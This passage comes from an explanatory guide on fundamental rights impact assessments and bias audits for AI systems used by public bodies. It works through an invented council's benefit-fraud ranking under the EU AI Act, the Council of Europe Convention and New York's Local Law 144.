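In the risk and impact assessment, the team rates each harm by its scale, scope, reversibility and probability. The first three are close to the tests in the Guiding Principles.

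The last part of the assessment is a mitigation plan. The team first tries to avoid each harm, then to reduce it, and uses restoration or compensation only for the harm that remains. The plan also covers how people can get a remedy. The team repeats the assessment as the system and its setting change.

To answer the questions about democracy and the rule of law, the council would have to look beyond the ranking's effects on individual claimants. It would have to consider whether elected councillors can find out how the ranking works, and whether a judge reviewing a suspended payment could find out why investigators opened the claimant's file.

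HUDERIA is non-binding guidance that supports a treaty, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. Article 16 of the Convention requires each state that joins to have measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and reducing the risks of AI. A state can use or adapt HUDERIA for this, or choose another method.

The Convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024, and the EU, the UK and the United States were among the first to sign. Signatories must ratify it before its duties apply to them. It enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. The city council should check the Council of Europe treaty office's current list of ratifications before treating the Convention as binding on its government. Even if it is binding, Article 16 places the duty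 on the state, so a city would have to carry out such an assessment only if national law required it.

### Which organisations Article 27 binds

Article 27 of the EU AI Act places a duty directly on organisations that use AI. The amended text, reproduced in RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, applies to two groups of deployers:

- public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, when they use almost any of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act
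- any organisation that uses high-risk AI to judge people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance

Many uses of high-risk AI fall outside both groups. A supermarket chain that screens job applicants with AI is using a high-risk system, but it doesn't have to write an FRIA, whereas a city council using the same software does. The vendor has no duty under Article 27 in either case.

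The exception for public bodies is critical infrastructure (point 2 of Annex III), which covers AI used as a safety component in running roads, digital networks, or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. For example, a public water company does not need an FRIA for AI that keeps its pipes at a safe pressure. Such systems mainly pose risks to physical safety, which other parts of the Act address. But the exception could also cover software that determines which district loses its heating first in a shortage, which would affect people's rights as well.

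The council's ranking is probably high-risk. Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Investigators read the files the ranking selects to find payments to reduce or reclaim, so the council would be wise to assume that it needs an FRIA, although a vendor could argue that the ranking only determines which files they read. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that do only minor or preparatory work, but never those that profile people, as the ranking does.

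A British council using the ranking for its own residents would not normally come under Article 27, but it could still use the six headings below as a template.

### The six required contents

Article 27(1) lists what the assessment must contain. The table shows what the council might write under each heading, using invented details.

| Required content | The council's answer |
|---|---|
| (a) The processes in which the deployer will use the system | Every Monday, investigators open the 40 highest-ranked files. Any investigator can suspend a payment. |
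| (b) How long and how often it will use the system | Two years at first. The model rescores all 40,000 claims each week. |
| (c) The people and groups likely to be affected | Claimants, their partners and children, and landlords waiting for rent. |
| (d) The specific risks of harm to them, taking account of the provider's information | Honest claimants may miss rent during a check. The vendor reports more errors for people with irregular incomes. |
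| (e) How the deployer will carry out human oversight | An investigator reads the whole file and can disregard the score. |
| (f) What it will do if the harm occurs, including internal governance and complaints | An emergency payment within two days, a complaints line, and a named manager who can stop the ranking. |

Heading (c) covers more than a DPIA must, because it includes people whose data the council does not process, such as a landlord. The word "specific" in heading (d) is also useful, because the council could not work out what to change from an entry like "possible impact on vulnerable groups".

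The list has some important gaps. It doesn't include alternatives to the system, or a test of whether using it is necessary and proportionate. Heading (f) covers measures for when a harm occurs, but the only preventive measure with its own heading is human oversight. The council could fill in all six headings without deciding whether the ranking should go ahead. A recital to the Act mentions involving stakeholders, but recitals explain the law without creating duties, and the final text left out an earlier proposal to give stakeholders six weeks to respond.

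*A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), by the civil society organisation ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, is written mainly for public authorities and divides the work into five phases. It warns against treating the FRIA as a checklist and insists that the assessment should inform the decision to deploy a system instead of justifying it afterwards. The council could follow this advice by adding a seventh heading for the decision and its reasons, signed by the person who made it.

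### The new date and the systems that can wait

Deployers were originally due to comply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in Annex III, because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. This law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to compliance vendor Aimperia's *Instant EU AI Act Compliance Tool*. A separate Digital Omnibus, still pending, would change the GDPR.

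Some public bodies will have longer to comply. If a high-risk system is already on the market or in use before 2 December 2027, the Act generally applies to it only after a significant change in its design. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. If the council launched its ranking in November 2027 and did not significantly change the design, it could use the ranking for 32 months without an FRIA.

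The delay may also cover councils that buy later. Under a recital in the European Parliament and Council text, the relevant date is when the first unit of a particular type and model went on the market. A council that buys an unchanged product in 2029 might therefore be able to wait until August 2030 if the vendor first sold it in 2027. The council still needs a DPIA in the meantime, and its duty to respect people's rights does not depend on the AI Act's timetable.

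### Reusing a DPIA and keeping the assessment current

The amending regulation also clarified that where a DPIA already meets a requirement in Article 27, the deployer may refer to the relevant section or copy it into the FRIA. For example, the council might reuse its description of the weekly ranking. It should be more careful with the risks, since a DPIA can leave out the landlord and the claimant's children. DPD en xarxa's combined template deals with this by having the team decide separately whether it needs each assessment before going through both.

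The duty applies to the first use of a system. In similar cases, a deployer may rely on an earlier FRIA or on an assessment by the provider. A provider could therefore offer the same document to many councils. The provider would know how the model works but not whether a particular council suspends payments immediately or waits for an interview, so each council would have to write at least heading (a) itself.

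The deployer must update the assessment when it considers that any of the six elements has changed or is out of date. Article 27 sets no review date, so a council that doesn't review its FRIA may not notice that it needs updating. The sensible times to check are when the model is retrained, benefit rules change, or investigators start to use the scores differently.

### Notification and publication

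After completing the assessment, the deployer sends the results and the filled-out template to its national market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the AI Act. An exception applies to certain systems that an authority has allowed onto the market early for exceptional reasons, such as public security.

The council can report a serious risk to the market surveillance authority and launch the ranking without waiting for a reply, because Article 27 has no equivalent of the GDPR's duty to consult the regulator about a high residual risk. The authority could investigate later, but the article does not require it to read the assessment before the launch.

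Article 27 doesn't require publication either, but another part of the Act requires public authorities to register their use of most high-risk systems in an EU database and include a summary of the FRIA's findings. Most of the database is open to the public, though entries on policing, migration and border control go into a restricted section. Banks and insurers do not have to register as deployers, so a customer refused a loan may have no way to see the assessment.

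National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain more than the summary. Under the amended Article 77, they can request documents they need for their work from the market surveillance authority, which must get them from the deployer if necessary. The European Parliament and Council added that these bodies and the authority should cooperate closely. Before the amendment, ENNHRI (2025), the network of European human rights institutions, pointed out that market surveillance authorities that identify risks to rights must also inform these bodies.

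### Fines for skipping the assessment

The Act's list of fines does not include Article 27. Article 99(4) sets fines of up to €15 million or, for a company, 3% of worldwide turnover if that is higher. These fines cover deployers who breach Article 26, which contains their general duties, such as following the instructions for use. The 2026 amendment added a point on cooperation between suppliers to this list but did not add Article 27.

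Skipping an FRIA can still lead to a penalty, because Article 99(1) requires EU countries to set penalties for any infringement of the Act. These may include fines, warnings and other measures, so the penalty for skipping an FRIA could differ between countries. Each country also decides how far its regulators can fine public authorities, so a council might receive a warning for an omission that would get a bank fined.

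Public bodies without an FRIA may also be at risk under their duty to register, which comes under Article 26 and can be enforced with fines. A council with no FRIA has no findings to summarise in the database, and a regulator might be able to act on the faulty registration. Nobody has tested this argument, since the duty has yet to begin.

### The Commission's draft template

On 16 November 2026, the European Commission released a draft of the questionnaire that deployers will fill in. Its *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* explains that the questions follow the structure of Article 27(1), from the deployer's processes to its plans for handling complaints. An accompanying notice covers which deployers need an assessment, when they must do it, and how their duty relates to the provider's.

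The consultation is open until 15 January 2027. The European Commission also invited deployers to try the draft on one of their own systems, but the deadline for volunteers was 4 December 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) notes that deployers will have to use the final version. It will also be available as an online tool.

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) contributed to the draft. According to its own research, many of those who develop, sell and use AI in high-risk areas don't know how to assess risks to rights systematically (FRA, 2025). FRA interviewed providers, deployers and experts in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The interviews can't show how common the problem is across the EU, but they suggest that many teams would be unsure what to write on a form with six headings.

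The template will improve matters only if its questions are more demanding than the article's headings. The council could use the consultation to suggest adding questions about what less intrusive method the deployer considered and what result would make it decide against the system. Deployers can already volunteer this information, but those with something to hide are unlikely to.

### Rating the risks to each right

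Article 27 requires deployers to identify risks but does not specify how to rate them. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) offers one way to do so, intended for EU-funded researchers. Mantelero wrote it for the European Commission's research department, which reviews the ethics of projects applying for funding. The document states that it is not official EU guidance, but Mantelero designed the method to fit the AI Act.

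Researchers rate each affected right separately as low, medium, high or very high. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the rating depends on the harm's likelihood, reach and gravity, and on how difficult it would be to repair. The method uses words instead of numerical scores, and researchers do not average the ratings for different rights. An annex gives examples of how AI can affect rights in 35 articles of the Charter, which should help teams that would otherwise consider only privacy.

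The ban on averaging prevents low scores for some rights from hiding a serious effect on another. Suppose the council rates the effect on social assistance as high, on private life as medium, and on education and freedom of expression as low. If it scored these as 3, 2, 1 and 1, the average would be 1.75, which is below medium, even though the ranking causes families to lose their benefits.

The Catalan data protection authority, APDCAT, has a similar model, which it presented to the Catalan parliament in January 2025 after applying it to four real cases. On 7 October 2026, it released free software that takes a team through the steps. Rijo (2026), in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*, explains that the team describes the system, selects the affected rights and gives each right four ratings. After the team enters its safeguards, the software recalculates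 the remaining risk and produces a report in PDF or Word.

The software runs on the user's own computer without sending data elsewhere, so the council could describe its fraud checks without passing the details to a vendor. It cannot check whether the answers are true, and APDCAT warns that the results depend on what the organisation enters. According to Rijo, Croatia, Brazil and the Basque Country have used the model as a reference. The model resembles the Commission's research guidance, but this is not independent support for the method, because Mantelero led the group behind the Catalan model too.

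The Dutch approach relies more on legal argument. It followed the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered many of them to repay large sums. The authority used a risk model that treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Later that year, researchers at Utrecht University published the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA) for the interior ministry.

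A team using FRAIA first discusses why it wants an algorithm, what data and model it will use, and how staff will act on the output. The last part is about rights. The team works through seven steps for each right:

1. Identify the right that the algorithm affects.
2. Check whether specific legislation applies.
3. Judge how seriously the algorithm would infringe the right.
4. State the aims of using it.
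5. Establish whether it would achieve those aims.
6. Consider whether a less intrusive method would do.
7. Weigh the aims against the infringement.

FRAIA's sixth step would make the council return to its DPIA and answer whether the 60 overpayments that simple rules would miss justify using the model. Under the Catalan model, the council could rate the harm, add safeguards and finish with a low remaining risk without considering that question.

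The Dutch parliament passed a motion in March 2022 calling for such assessments to be compulsory before public bodies use algorithms to evaluate people. This did not make FRAIA a general legal requirement, because a motion is not a law. FRAIA takes longer to complete than a set of ratings, and the team needs someone who understands proportionality in law, whom a small council may not have.

### Rating social assistance for the council's ranking

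Article 34 of the EU Charter recognises a right to social and housing assistance for people who lack sufficient resources. The council can use Mantelero's four considerations to rate the effect on this right.

Suppose investigators check 2,000 claims a year and suspend payments in 200 cases before they know the outcome. In the trial, 82% of the highest-ranked claimants had no overpayment, so about 164 of the 200 may have done nothing wrong. The council then considers requiring investigators to speak to the claimant before suspending anything, and continuing to pay the part of the benefit that covers rent. It expects these safeguards to leave about ten wrongful suspensions a year.

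| | Original plan | With both safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is the harm? | Very high, since it will happen every year | High, since some mistakes will remain |
| How many people could it reach? | Low, about 164 of 40,000 claimants | Low, about ten |
| How bad would it be? | Very high, as families could lose their homes | Medium, as money for food and bills may be late |
| How hard would it be to put right? | Very high if a family is evicted | Low, with an emergency payment in two days |
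| Overall | Very high | Medium |

The overall ratings are judgements, and another team might rate the original plan "high" because the harm reaches so few claimants. That would be a mistake under the UN Guiding Principles, where one ground is enough to make a harm severe. Rating each right separately prevents the council from offsetting one right against another, but the council could still lower the rating for a single right because there are few victims. To avoid this, it could adopt a rule that no right gets an overall rating below "high" while the harm is very grave and very hard to remedy.

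The apparent size of the problem also depends on the comparison group. The 164 people are 0.4% of all claimants but 82% of those whose payments stop. The council should record both figures, because the first alone makes the problem look negligible.

The council also has to decide how to respond to a "medium" rating. It could accept ten wrongful suspensions, pay claimants in full until the check ends, or drop the ranking. The table shows which harms need attention but doesn't determine which option to choose.

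### Whether rights can be graded at all

Some lawyers and campaigners object to this whole approach. Access Now, a digital rights group, argued in 2021 that the EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks. On this view, a right is a limit on what the authorities may do to a person. If the council may not cut off a family's income without a fair procedure, it makes no sense to speak of doing so at a "medium" level. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin described rights as "trumps" because they defeat ordinary arguments about what would benefit society as a whole. A scale instead encourages officials to look for the level of harm they can accept on somebody else's behalf.

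The law supports part of this objection. A few rights, such as the right not to be tortured, allow no exceptions. Most others can be limited, but under Article 52 of the Charter, a limit must have a basis in law and leave the essence of the right intact. It must also be necessary and proportionate, and serve a genuine public interest or protect other people's rights. A limit that fails any of these tests is unlawful, even if it has a low rating.

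A Dutch government system called SyRI combined records from several public agencies to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. In February 2020, a court in The Hague accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim but ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life, largely because the system was too opaque to check properly. A privacy rating of "medium" would not have helped the government, because the court was deciding whether the law struck a fair balance.

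Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, traces the FRIA to earlier human rights assessments and works within the Act's risk-based approach. His method partly answers the objection to this approach. The team grades the expected harm to people who hold a right, and that harm varies. For example, a payment that arrives two days late harms a family less than an eviction. Grading the harm need not imply that the right is weaker. Because the team rates each right separately and in words, it can't offset a serious harm to one right with good results for the others.

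This is a good answer to the fear that officials will add up rights like points in the Canadian questionnaire, but it is less convincing on acceptable risk. Once a team has reduced a rating from "very high" to "medium", it will be tempted to treat the matter as settled, even if it has not shown that the remaining interference is lawful or necessary. A coloured risk rating could also hide the team's reasoning about rights. Rijo reports a similar complaint about DPIAs in Mantelero's own guidance, that teams justify their decisions in the language of data protection, which hides their reasoning about other rights.

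The council can use both methods if it keeps their purposes separate. Ratings help it decide which harms to work on first and whether a safeguard has made a difference. The legal tests, which FRAIA sets out in order, determine whether the council may use the ranking at all, so it should apply them before spending money on safeguards. For example, if no law allows the council to use old investigation files in this way, it has to stop, however low the ratings are.

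## Bias assessment and bias audit

Whether the council may use its ranking depends partly on how the ranking treats different groups. The council can examine this through a bias assessment or a bias audit, but people often use the same name for both. In a bias assessment, the team reviews each stage of the project for points where bias could enter, while in a bias audit, someone counts the outcomes for each group and compares them. A council that asks a vendor for "a bias assessment" might therefore receive either a discussion of training data or a single ratio comparing outcomes between groups.

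The council needs both a review to suggest why non-nationals might fare worse and a measurement to show the size of any gap. The team should start with the review, because it can do that before it has a model to measure.

### Where bias can enter

Records can be accurate and still reflect past unfairness. Suppose the council offered its claim form only in English for ten years, which caused claimants who read English poorly to make more mistakes. A model trained on records from those years will treat people like them as a risk.

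The choice of whom to investigate can also distort the sample. If investigators opened one in ten claims by non-nationals and one in fifty by nationals, and both groups make mistakes equally often, the files will still show five times as many proven mistakes per non-national claim. A group can be so rare in the data that the model learns little about it. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, warns that hiring tools built on data that does not reflect all workers can shut out qualified people. She formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces workplace discrimination law.

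Labels, the recorded outcomes from which the model learns, are another source of bias. Two claimants may each have forgotten to report a pay rise of the same size, but an investigator may have written "concealment" in one file and "misunderstanding" in the other. To test for this, the team could remove names and nationalities from a hundred old files and ask a second investigator to relabel them.

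Deleting the nationality field does not solve the problem, because other fields can act as proxies for it, such as a request for an interpreter or a recently issued national insurance number. The team can train a second model to predict nationality from the remaining fields. If its predictions are accurate, the ranking could be relying on the same information.

Bias can also enter after the model has produced its scores. The European Parliament and Council recognised that deployers as well as providers can cause bias when they amended the AI Act in 2026. For example, an investigator might suspend payments sooner when a claimant struggles to explain herself on the phone. Her case then becomes part of the training records, and the next version of the model ranks similar people higher.

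### The ranking's results for two groups

Suppose the model flags 2,000 of the council's 40,000 claims for investigation. A "wrong" claim here is one that pays the claimant too much, and 2% of claims in each group are wrong. (These figures are invented and separate from those of the trial in the DPIA.)

| | Nationals | Non-nationals |
|---|---|---|
| All claims | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong claims | 600 | 200 |
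| Claims the model flags | 1,200 | 800 |
| Flagged claims that are wrong | 480 | 160 |
| Flagged claims that are correct | 720 | 640 |

The council can calculate at least four measures from these counts.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Nationals | Non-nationals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | Flags ÷ all claims | 4% | 8% |
| False-flag rate | Correct claims flagged ÷ all correct claims | 720 ÷ 29,400 = 2.45% | 640 ÷ 9,800 = 6.53% |
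| Share of flags that are right | Wrong claims flagged ÷ all flags | 40% | 20% |
| Detection rate | Wrong claims flagged ÷ all wrong claims | 80% | 80% |

A vendor could truthfully report that the model detects wrong claims equally well in both groups. But an honest non-national is 2.7 times as likely as an honest national to be investigated, and four out of five investigations of non-nationals will find nothing wrong. The detection rate matters most to a finance director who wants the money back, while the false-flag rate matters most to claimants who have done nothing wrong.

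The measures also differ in how hard they are to obtain. The council can count flags on the first day, and it learns what share of them are right once investigators finish their checks. To find the detection rate, it also needs to know how many wrong claims the model missed. Nationals have 120 of these among 28,800 unflagged claims, so a random check of 1,000 would find about four. Without such checks, there is little evidence for a vendor's claim of equal detection.

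### The four-fifths rule

American employers often judge gaps in selection rates by the four-fifths rule. Under this guideline, US enforcement agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. For example, if an employer selects 50% of male applicants and 40% of female applicants, the ratio is 0.8 and the employer just passes.

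The rule was written for hiring, where selection is good news. In the council's project, selection means an investigation, and the result depends on which outcome the team counts:

- The flag rates are 4% and 8%. The ratio is 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5, so the ranking fails.
- The shares of claims that the model leaves alone are 96% and 92%. The ratio is 92 ÷ 96 = 0.96, so the ranking passes comfortably.

Both calculations use the same 2,000 flags. The second is closer to the original rule, because it compares rates of a favourable outcome, but it is nearly useless here. If the model put all 2,000 flags on non-nationals, 80% of non-nationals and 100% of nationals would not be flagged. The ratio would be 0.8, so the ranking would still pass. When a harm is rare, the council should compare the rates of harm and publish the underlying counts.

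Even in hiring, the rule does not determine whether an employer has broken the law. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) quotes the EEOC's description of it as "merely a rule of thumb". Its future in federal enforcement is also uncertain, because the Trump administration is attacking the wider protection against what British law calls indirect discrimination (Burrows, September 2026). British equality law has no equivalent threshold.

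### Why the measures cannot all be equal

Whether the vendor can make all four measures equal depends on the base rate, which is the share of each group's claims that are wrong.

Suppose 4% of the 10,000 claims from non-nationals were wrong, instead of 2%. A model with the same 80% detection rate would find 320 of the 400 wrong claims. If 40% of its flags were right, as for nationals, it would make 800 flags, and 480 of them would fall on correct claims. The false-flag rate would be 480 ÷ 9,600, or 5%, about double the rate for nationals. The council could lower it to the nationals' rate of 2.45% by allowing only 235 false flags, but then 58% of the flags would be right, compared with 40% for nationals.

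The general relationship is:

false-flag rate = [b ÷ (1 − b)] × d × [(1 − p) ÷ p]

Here b is the base rate, d the detection rate and p the share of flags that are right. If two groups have the same d and p but a different b, their false-flag rates must differ, unless the model never flags a correct claim or never finds a wrong one. So when base rates differ, somebody has to choose which measure to equalise, and that choice determines who bears the mistakes.

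The calculation also shows that a flag rate reveals little by itself. The model flags 8% of non-nationals' claims whether 2% or 4% of those claims are wrong. Its flags are equally reliable for both groups if 4% are wrong, but half as reliable for non-nationals if 2% are wrong.

The council can't justify the disparity on mathematical grounds, because its base rates are equal. A model that found the same 160 wrong claims among non-nationals with 400 flags instead of 800 would match the results for nationals on every measure. Such a model may be difficult to build if the council holds less useful data about non-nationals.

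However, the council would need good evidence that the base rates are equal. Its old files can't supply this, and even a random check would leave some doubt. If it checked a random 1,000 claims from each group and found 20 wrong in each, the true rate for either group could be between about 1.2% and 3.1%. Those checks would take a year of the investigators' time.

### New York City's compulsory bias audits

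New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the requirement. Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since 5 July 2023, applies to automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. The law does not cover benefits, so it would not require an audit of a ranking like the council's, even in New York.

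The employer or employment agency that uses the tool is responsible for the bias audit. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the official guidance, explains that a vendor may arrange an audit of its own product but is not responsible for one. The auditor must be independent, which excludes anyone who works for the employer or the vendor, has a material financial interest in either, or helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. The city does not approve auditors.

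The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the department's rules, this means that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. Two companies can therefore use the same software while only one needs an audit.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

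impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median. This can miss a disparity that affects who is chosen. If an employer interviews only the top 5%, one group could be almost absent from the interviews even though equal shares of each group scored above the median. The method would also be a poor fit for the council's ranking, since investigators look only at the highest-scoring claims.

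The employer must post a summary of the latest audit on its website, with the rates, the ratios, the source of the data and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. It must renew the audit every year, and it must tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The law does not require the auditor to examine disability or age, or the employer to act on a bad result, although other discrimination laws still apply.

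Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. *Null Compliance* calculates a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year, but notes that the law does not specify whether violations are counted per tool, per applicant or per job advertisement. A discrimination claim could cost an employer much more, so an employer with a poor ratio may find it cheaper to risk the penalty than to publish the ratio.

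### What the published audits contain

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students looked through the websites of 391 employers as if they were applying for jobs. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%).

These figures do not show that 95% of the employers broke the law. An employer that published no audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or might be withholding an audit. An outsider can't tell which. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that the public can confirm when an employer has complied but can't confirm a violation.

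The same discretion affects the published results. According to Gerchick and colleagues, 96% of the impact ratios in that first group of audits were above 0.8. That may mean the tools were fair, or that employers with worse ratios did not publish them.

Gerchick and colleagues gathered all 116 audits they could find up to early November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is consistent with the 96%, because each audit contains many ratios and only one has to be low for the audit to count towards the 53%. All the low ratios involved race, either alone or combined with sex.

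Missing data make the ratios much less certain, because many applicants do not state their race or sex. In an invented example, a tool selects 100 of 500 white applicants (20%) and 90 of 500 Black applicants (18%), which gives a ratio of 0.9. Another 200 applicants did not state their race. If all of them were Black and the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 90 ÷ 700, or 12.9%, and the ratio would be 0.64.

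Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits. In the worst case, which they accept is unlikely, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure was 28%. The city forbids auditors to fill these gaps by using software to guess people's race or sex. This protects applicants from wrong guesses, but it means auditors can reduce the gaps only by persuading more people to answer.

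Some audits revealed almost nothing about the tool in use. One auditor used a random number generator to create the scores of imaginary applicants. Auditors may also pool data from several employers, and the official guidance does not require the pooled data to come from similar jobs. Suppose a tool selects 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women for warehouse work, and 30 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women for office work. The ratio of the lower selection rate to the higher is 0.5 for each job, but 1.0 for the pooled data, because the tool selected 90 of 200 people in each group.

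Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports on a Stanford study in which hiring tools could pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules leave much to the auditor, including how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. A council that commissions its own audit should therefore specify these things in the contract and ask for results for each type of benefit as well as for the whole caseload.

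### Enforcement in New York

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, mainly by waiting for complaints. In June 2025, its commissioner at the time told the city council that the department had received few complaints, was not an expert in AI or discrimination, and had been given no new resources for the work (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

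Six months later, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the enforcement "ineffective". *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's complaints line and that 75% of these calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer. The small number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers comply.

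DCWP reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. All 32 were on researchers' lists of employers that had published something, so neither review covered employers that had not published anything.

Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits and so benefits from stricter enforcement, report that the department accepted ten of the thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff and review audits more thoroughly. It declined to look for violations beyond those that people report, to research why it receives so few complaints, or to fully investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

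The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given him more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, lists algorithmic decision-making among his priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. In October 2026, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that his AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

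It is too early to say whether employers now comply more often. The duties appear unchanged on the department's website, and much of Levine's early work has concerned prices and subscriptions. A penalty against an employer that had published no audit would be a useful sign, because the department would have to establish what software the employer uses and how much weight it gives the output.

### The EU's rules on examining data

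The EU AI Act instead focuses on the data used to develop a system. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination. Providers must also take suitable measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. For systems like the council's ranking, these duties start on 2 December 2027.

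Article 10 suits a review that comes before measurement, and it leaves the provider to decide how to measure. It does not prescribe an impact ratio, a pass mark, an independent auditor or publication of the results. A council that buys its model has no duty under Article 10, although another article requires it to make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative.

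Testing for bias raises a privacy problem. To find out whether the ranking treats ethnic groups differently, the council has to know claimants' ethnicity, which is special category data under the GDPR. The original AI Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use such data to look for bias. Since July 2026, a new Article 4a has extended this permission to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models.

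The processing must be strictly necessary, and six conditions apply:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical limits prevent reuse, and measures such as replacing names with codes protect the data.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
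- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not have worked.

The council does not need this permission to compare nationals with non-nationals, because nationality, like age and sex, is not one of the GDPR's special categories. It would need a legal basis of this kind to compare claimants by ethnicity or disability. A British council can't rely on Article 4a, but the Data Protection Act 2018 has its own condition for monitoring equality.

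Two of the conditions could cause trouble. The ban on access by other parties, read literally, might stop the council from giving ethnicity data to an outside auditor. The council could run the auditor's code on its own computers and hand over only the totals, but then the auditor would have to trust the council's data. The deletion rule is also hard to combine with regular monitoring, because the council has to test the model again after each retraining. Results on old data may not hold for live claims, as Amsterdam found with its own welfare model.

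Article 4a also states that the wider permission creates no duty to look for bias, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) repeats this in its advice to companies. A deployer that does not want to know how its system treats ethnic minorities can therefore leave the permission unused. Councils that want to use it still have to persuade claimants to disclose their ethnicity to the office that investigates them.

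### Equal figures and fair treatment

Suppose the council's leader wants the disparity gone by Friday. The data team could simply flag another 1,200 nationals at random. Only about five of those claims would be wrong, so 1,195 more honest people would face an investigation. The figures would improve remarkably:

| Measure | Nationals before | Nationals after | Non-nationals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 4% | 8% | 8% |
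| False-flag rate | 2.45% | 6.51% | 6.53% |
| Share of flags that are right | 40% | 20.2% | 20% |
| Detection rate | 80% | 80.8% | 80% |

The ranking would now pass almost any bias audit, although no non-national would be better off. All these measures compare groups, so they can't show whether the council should be treating anybody this way. If the council's real purpose is to frighten people out of claiming, equal rates do not make that purpose legitimate.

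The figures also can't show which disparity is unlawful. In Britain that depends on whether the model uses nationality itself and, if not, on whether the council can justify using the features that produce the gap. Burrows makes a similar point about American hiring law, where the test for any screening device is whether it measures "what the job requires".

A measurement can still supply evidence for that legal argument if the team uses it to compare versions of the model. Suppose the ranking adds points when a claimant has asked for an interpreter, and that without this feature the model flags 500 non-nationals instead of 800 and finds 150 wrong claims among them instead of 160. The council would have to explain why finding ten more wrong claims was worth investigating 290 more people whose claims were correct.

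## How affected communities help identify harms before a system is built

The council could test the interpreter feature only because someone on its team suspected a problem with it. Other features may do just as much harm without anyone in the office noticing, because nobody there lives on benefits. Claimants, carers and advice workers know things that the council's data doesn't show, and the best time to ask them is before the data team starts work.

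The Alan Turing Institute, which designed the stakeholder impact assessment (SIA), also has a process for engaging affected people. Its *Stakeholder Engagement Process Activity Booklet* (2025), produced with staff at the Ministry of Justice, is a short version of that process. The team works out whom the system may affect, reflects on its own background, decides how much influence to offer people, and then chooses a method for engaging them.

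### Finding the people with most to lose

The booklet lists questions for identifying stakeholders. The team considers which groups the system will affect most, which need its benefits most, which have the most and least power, and whose rights are at stake.

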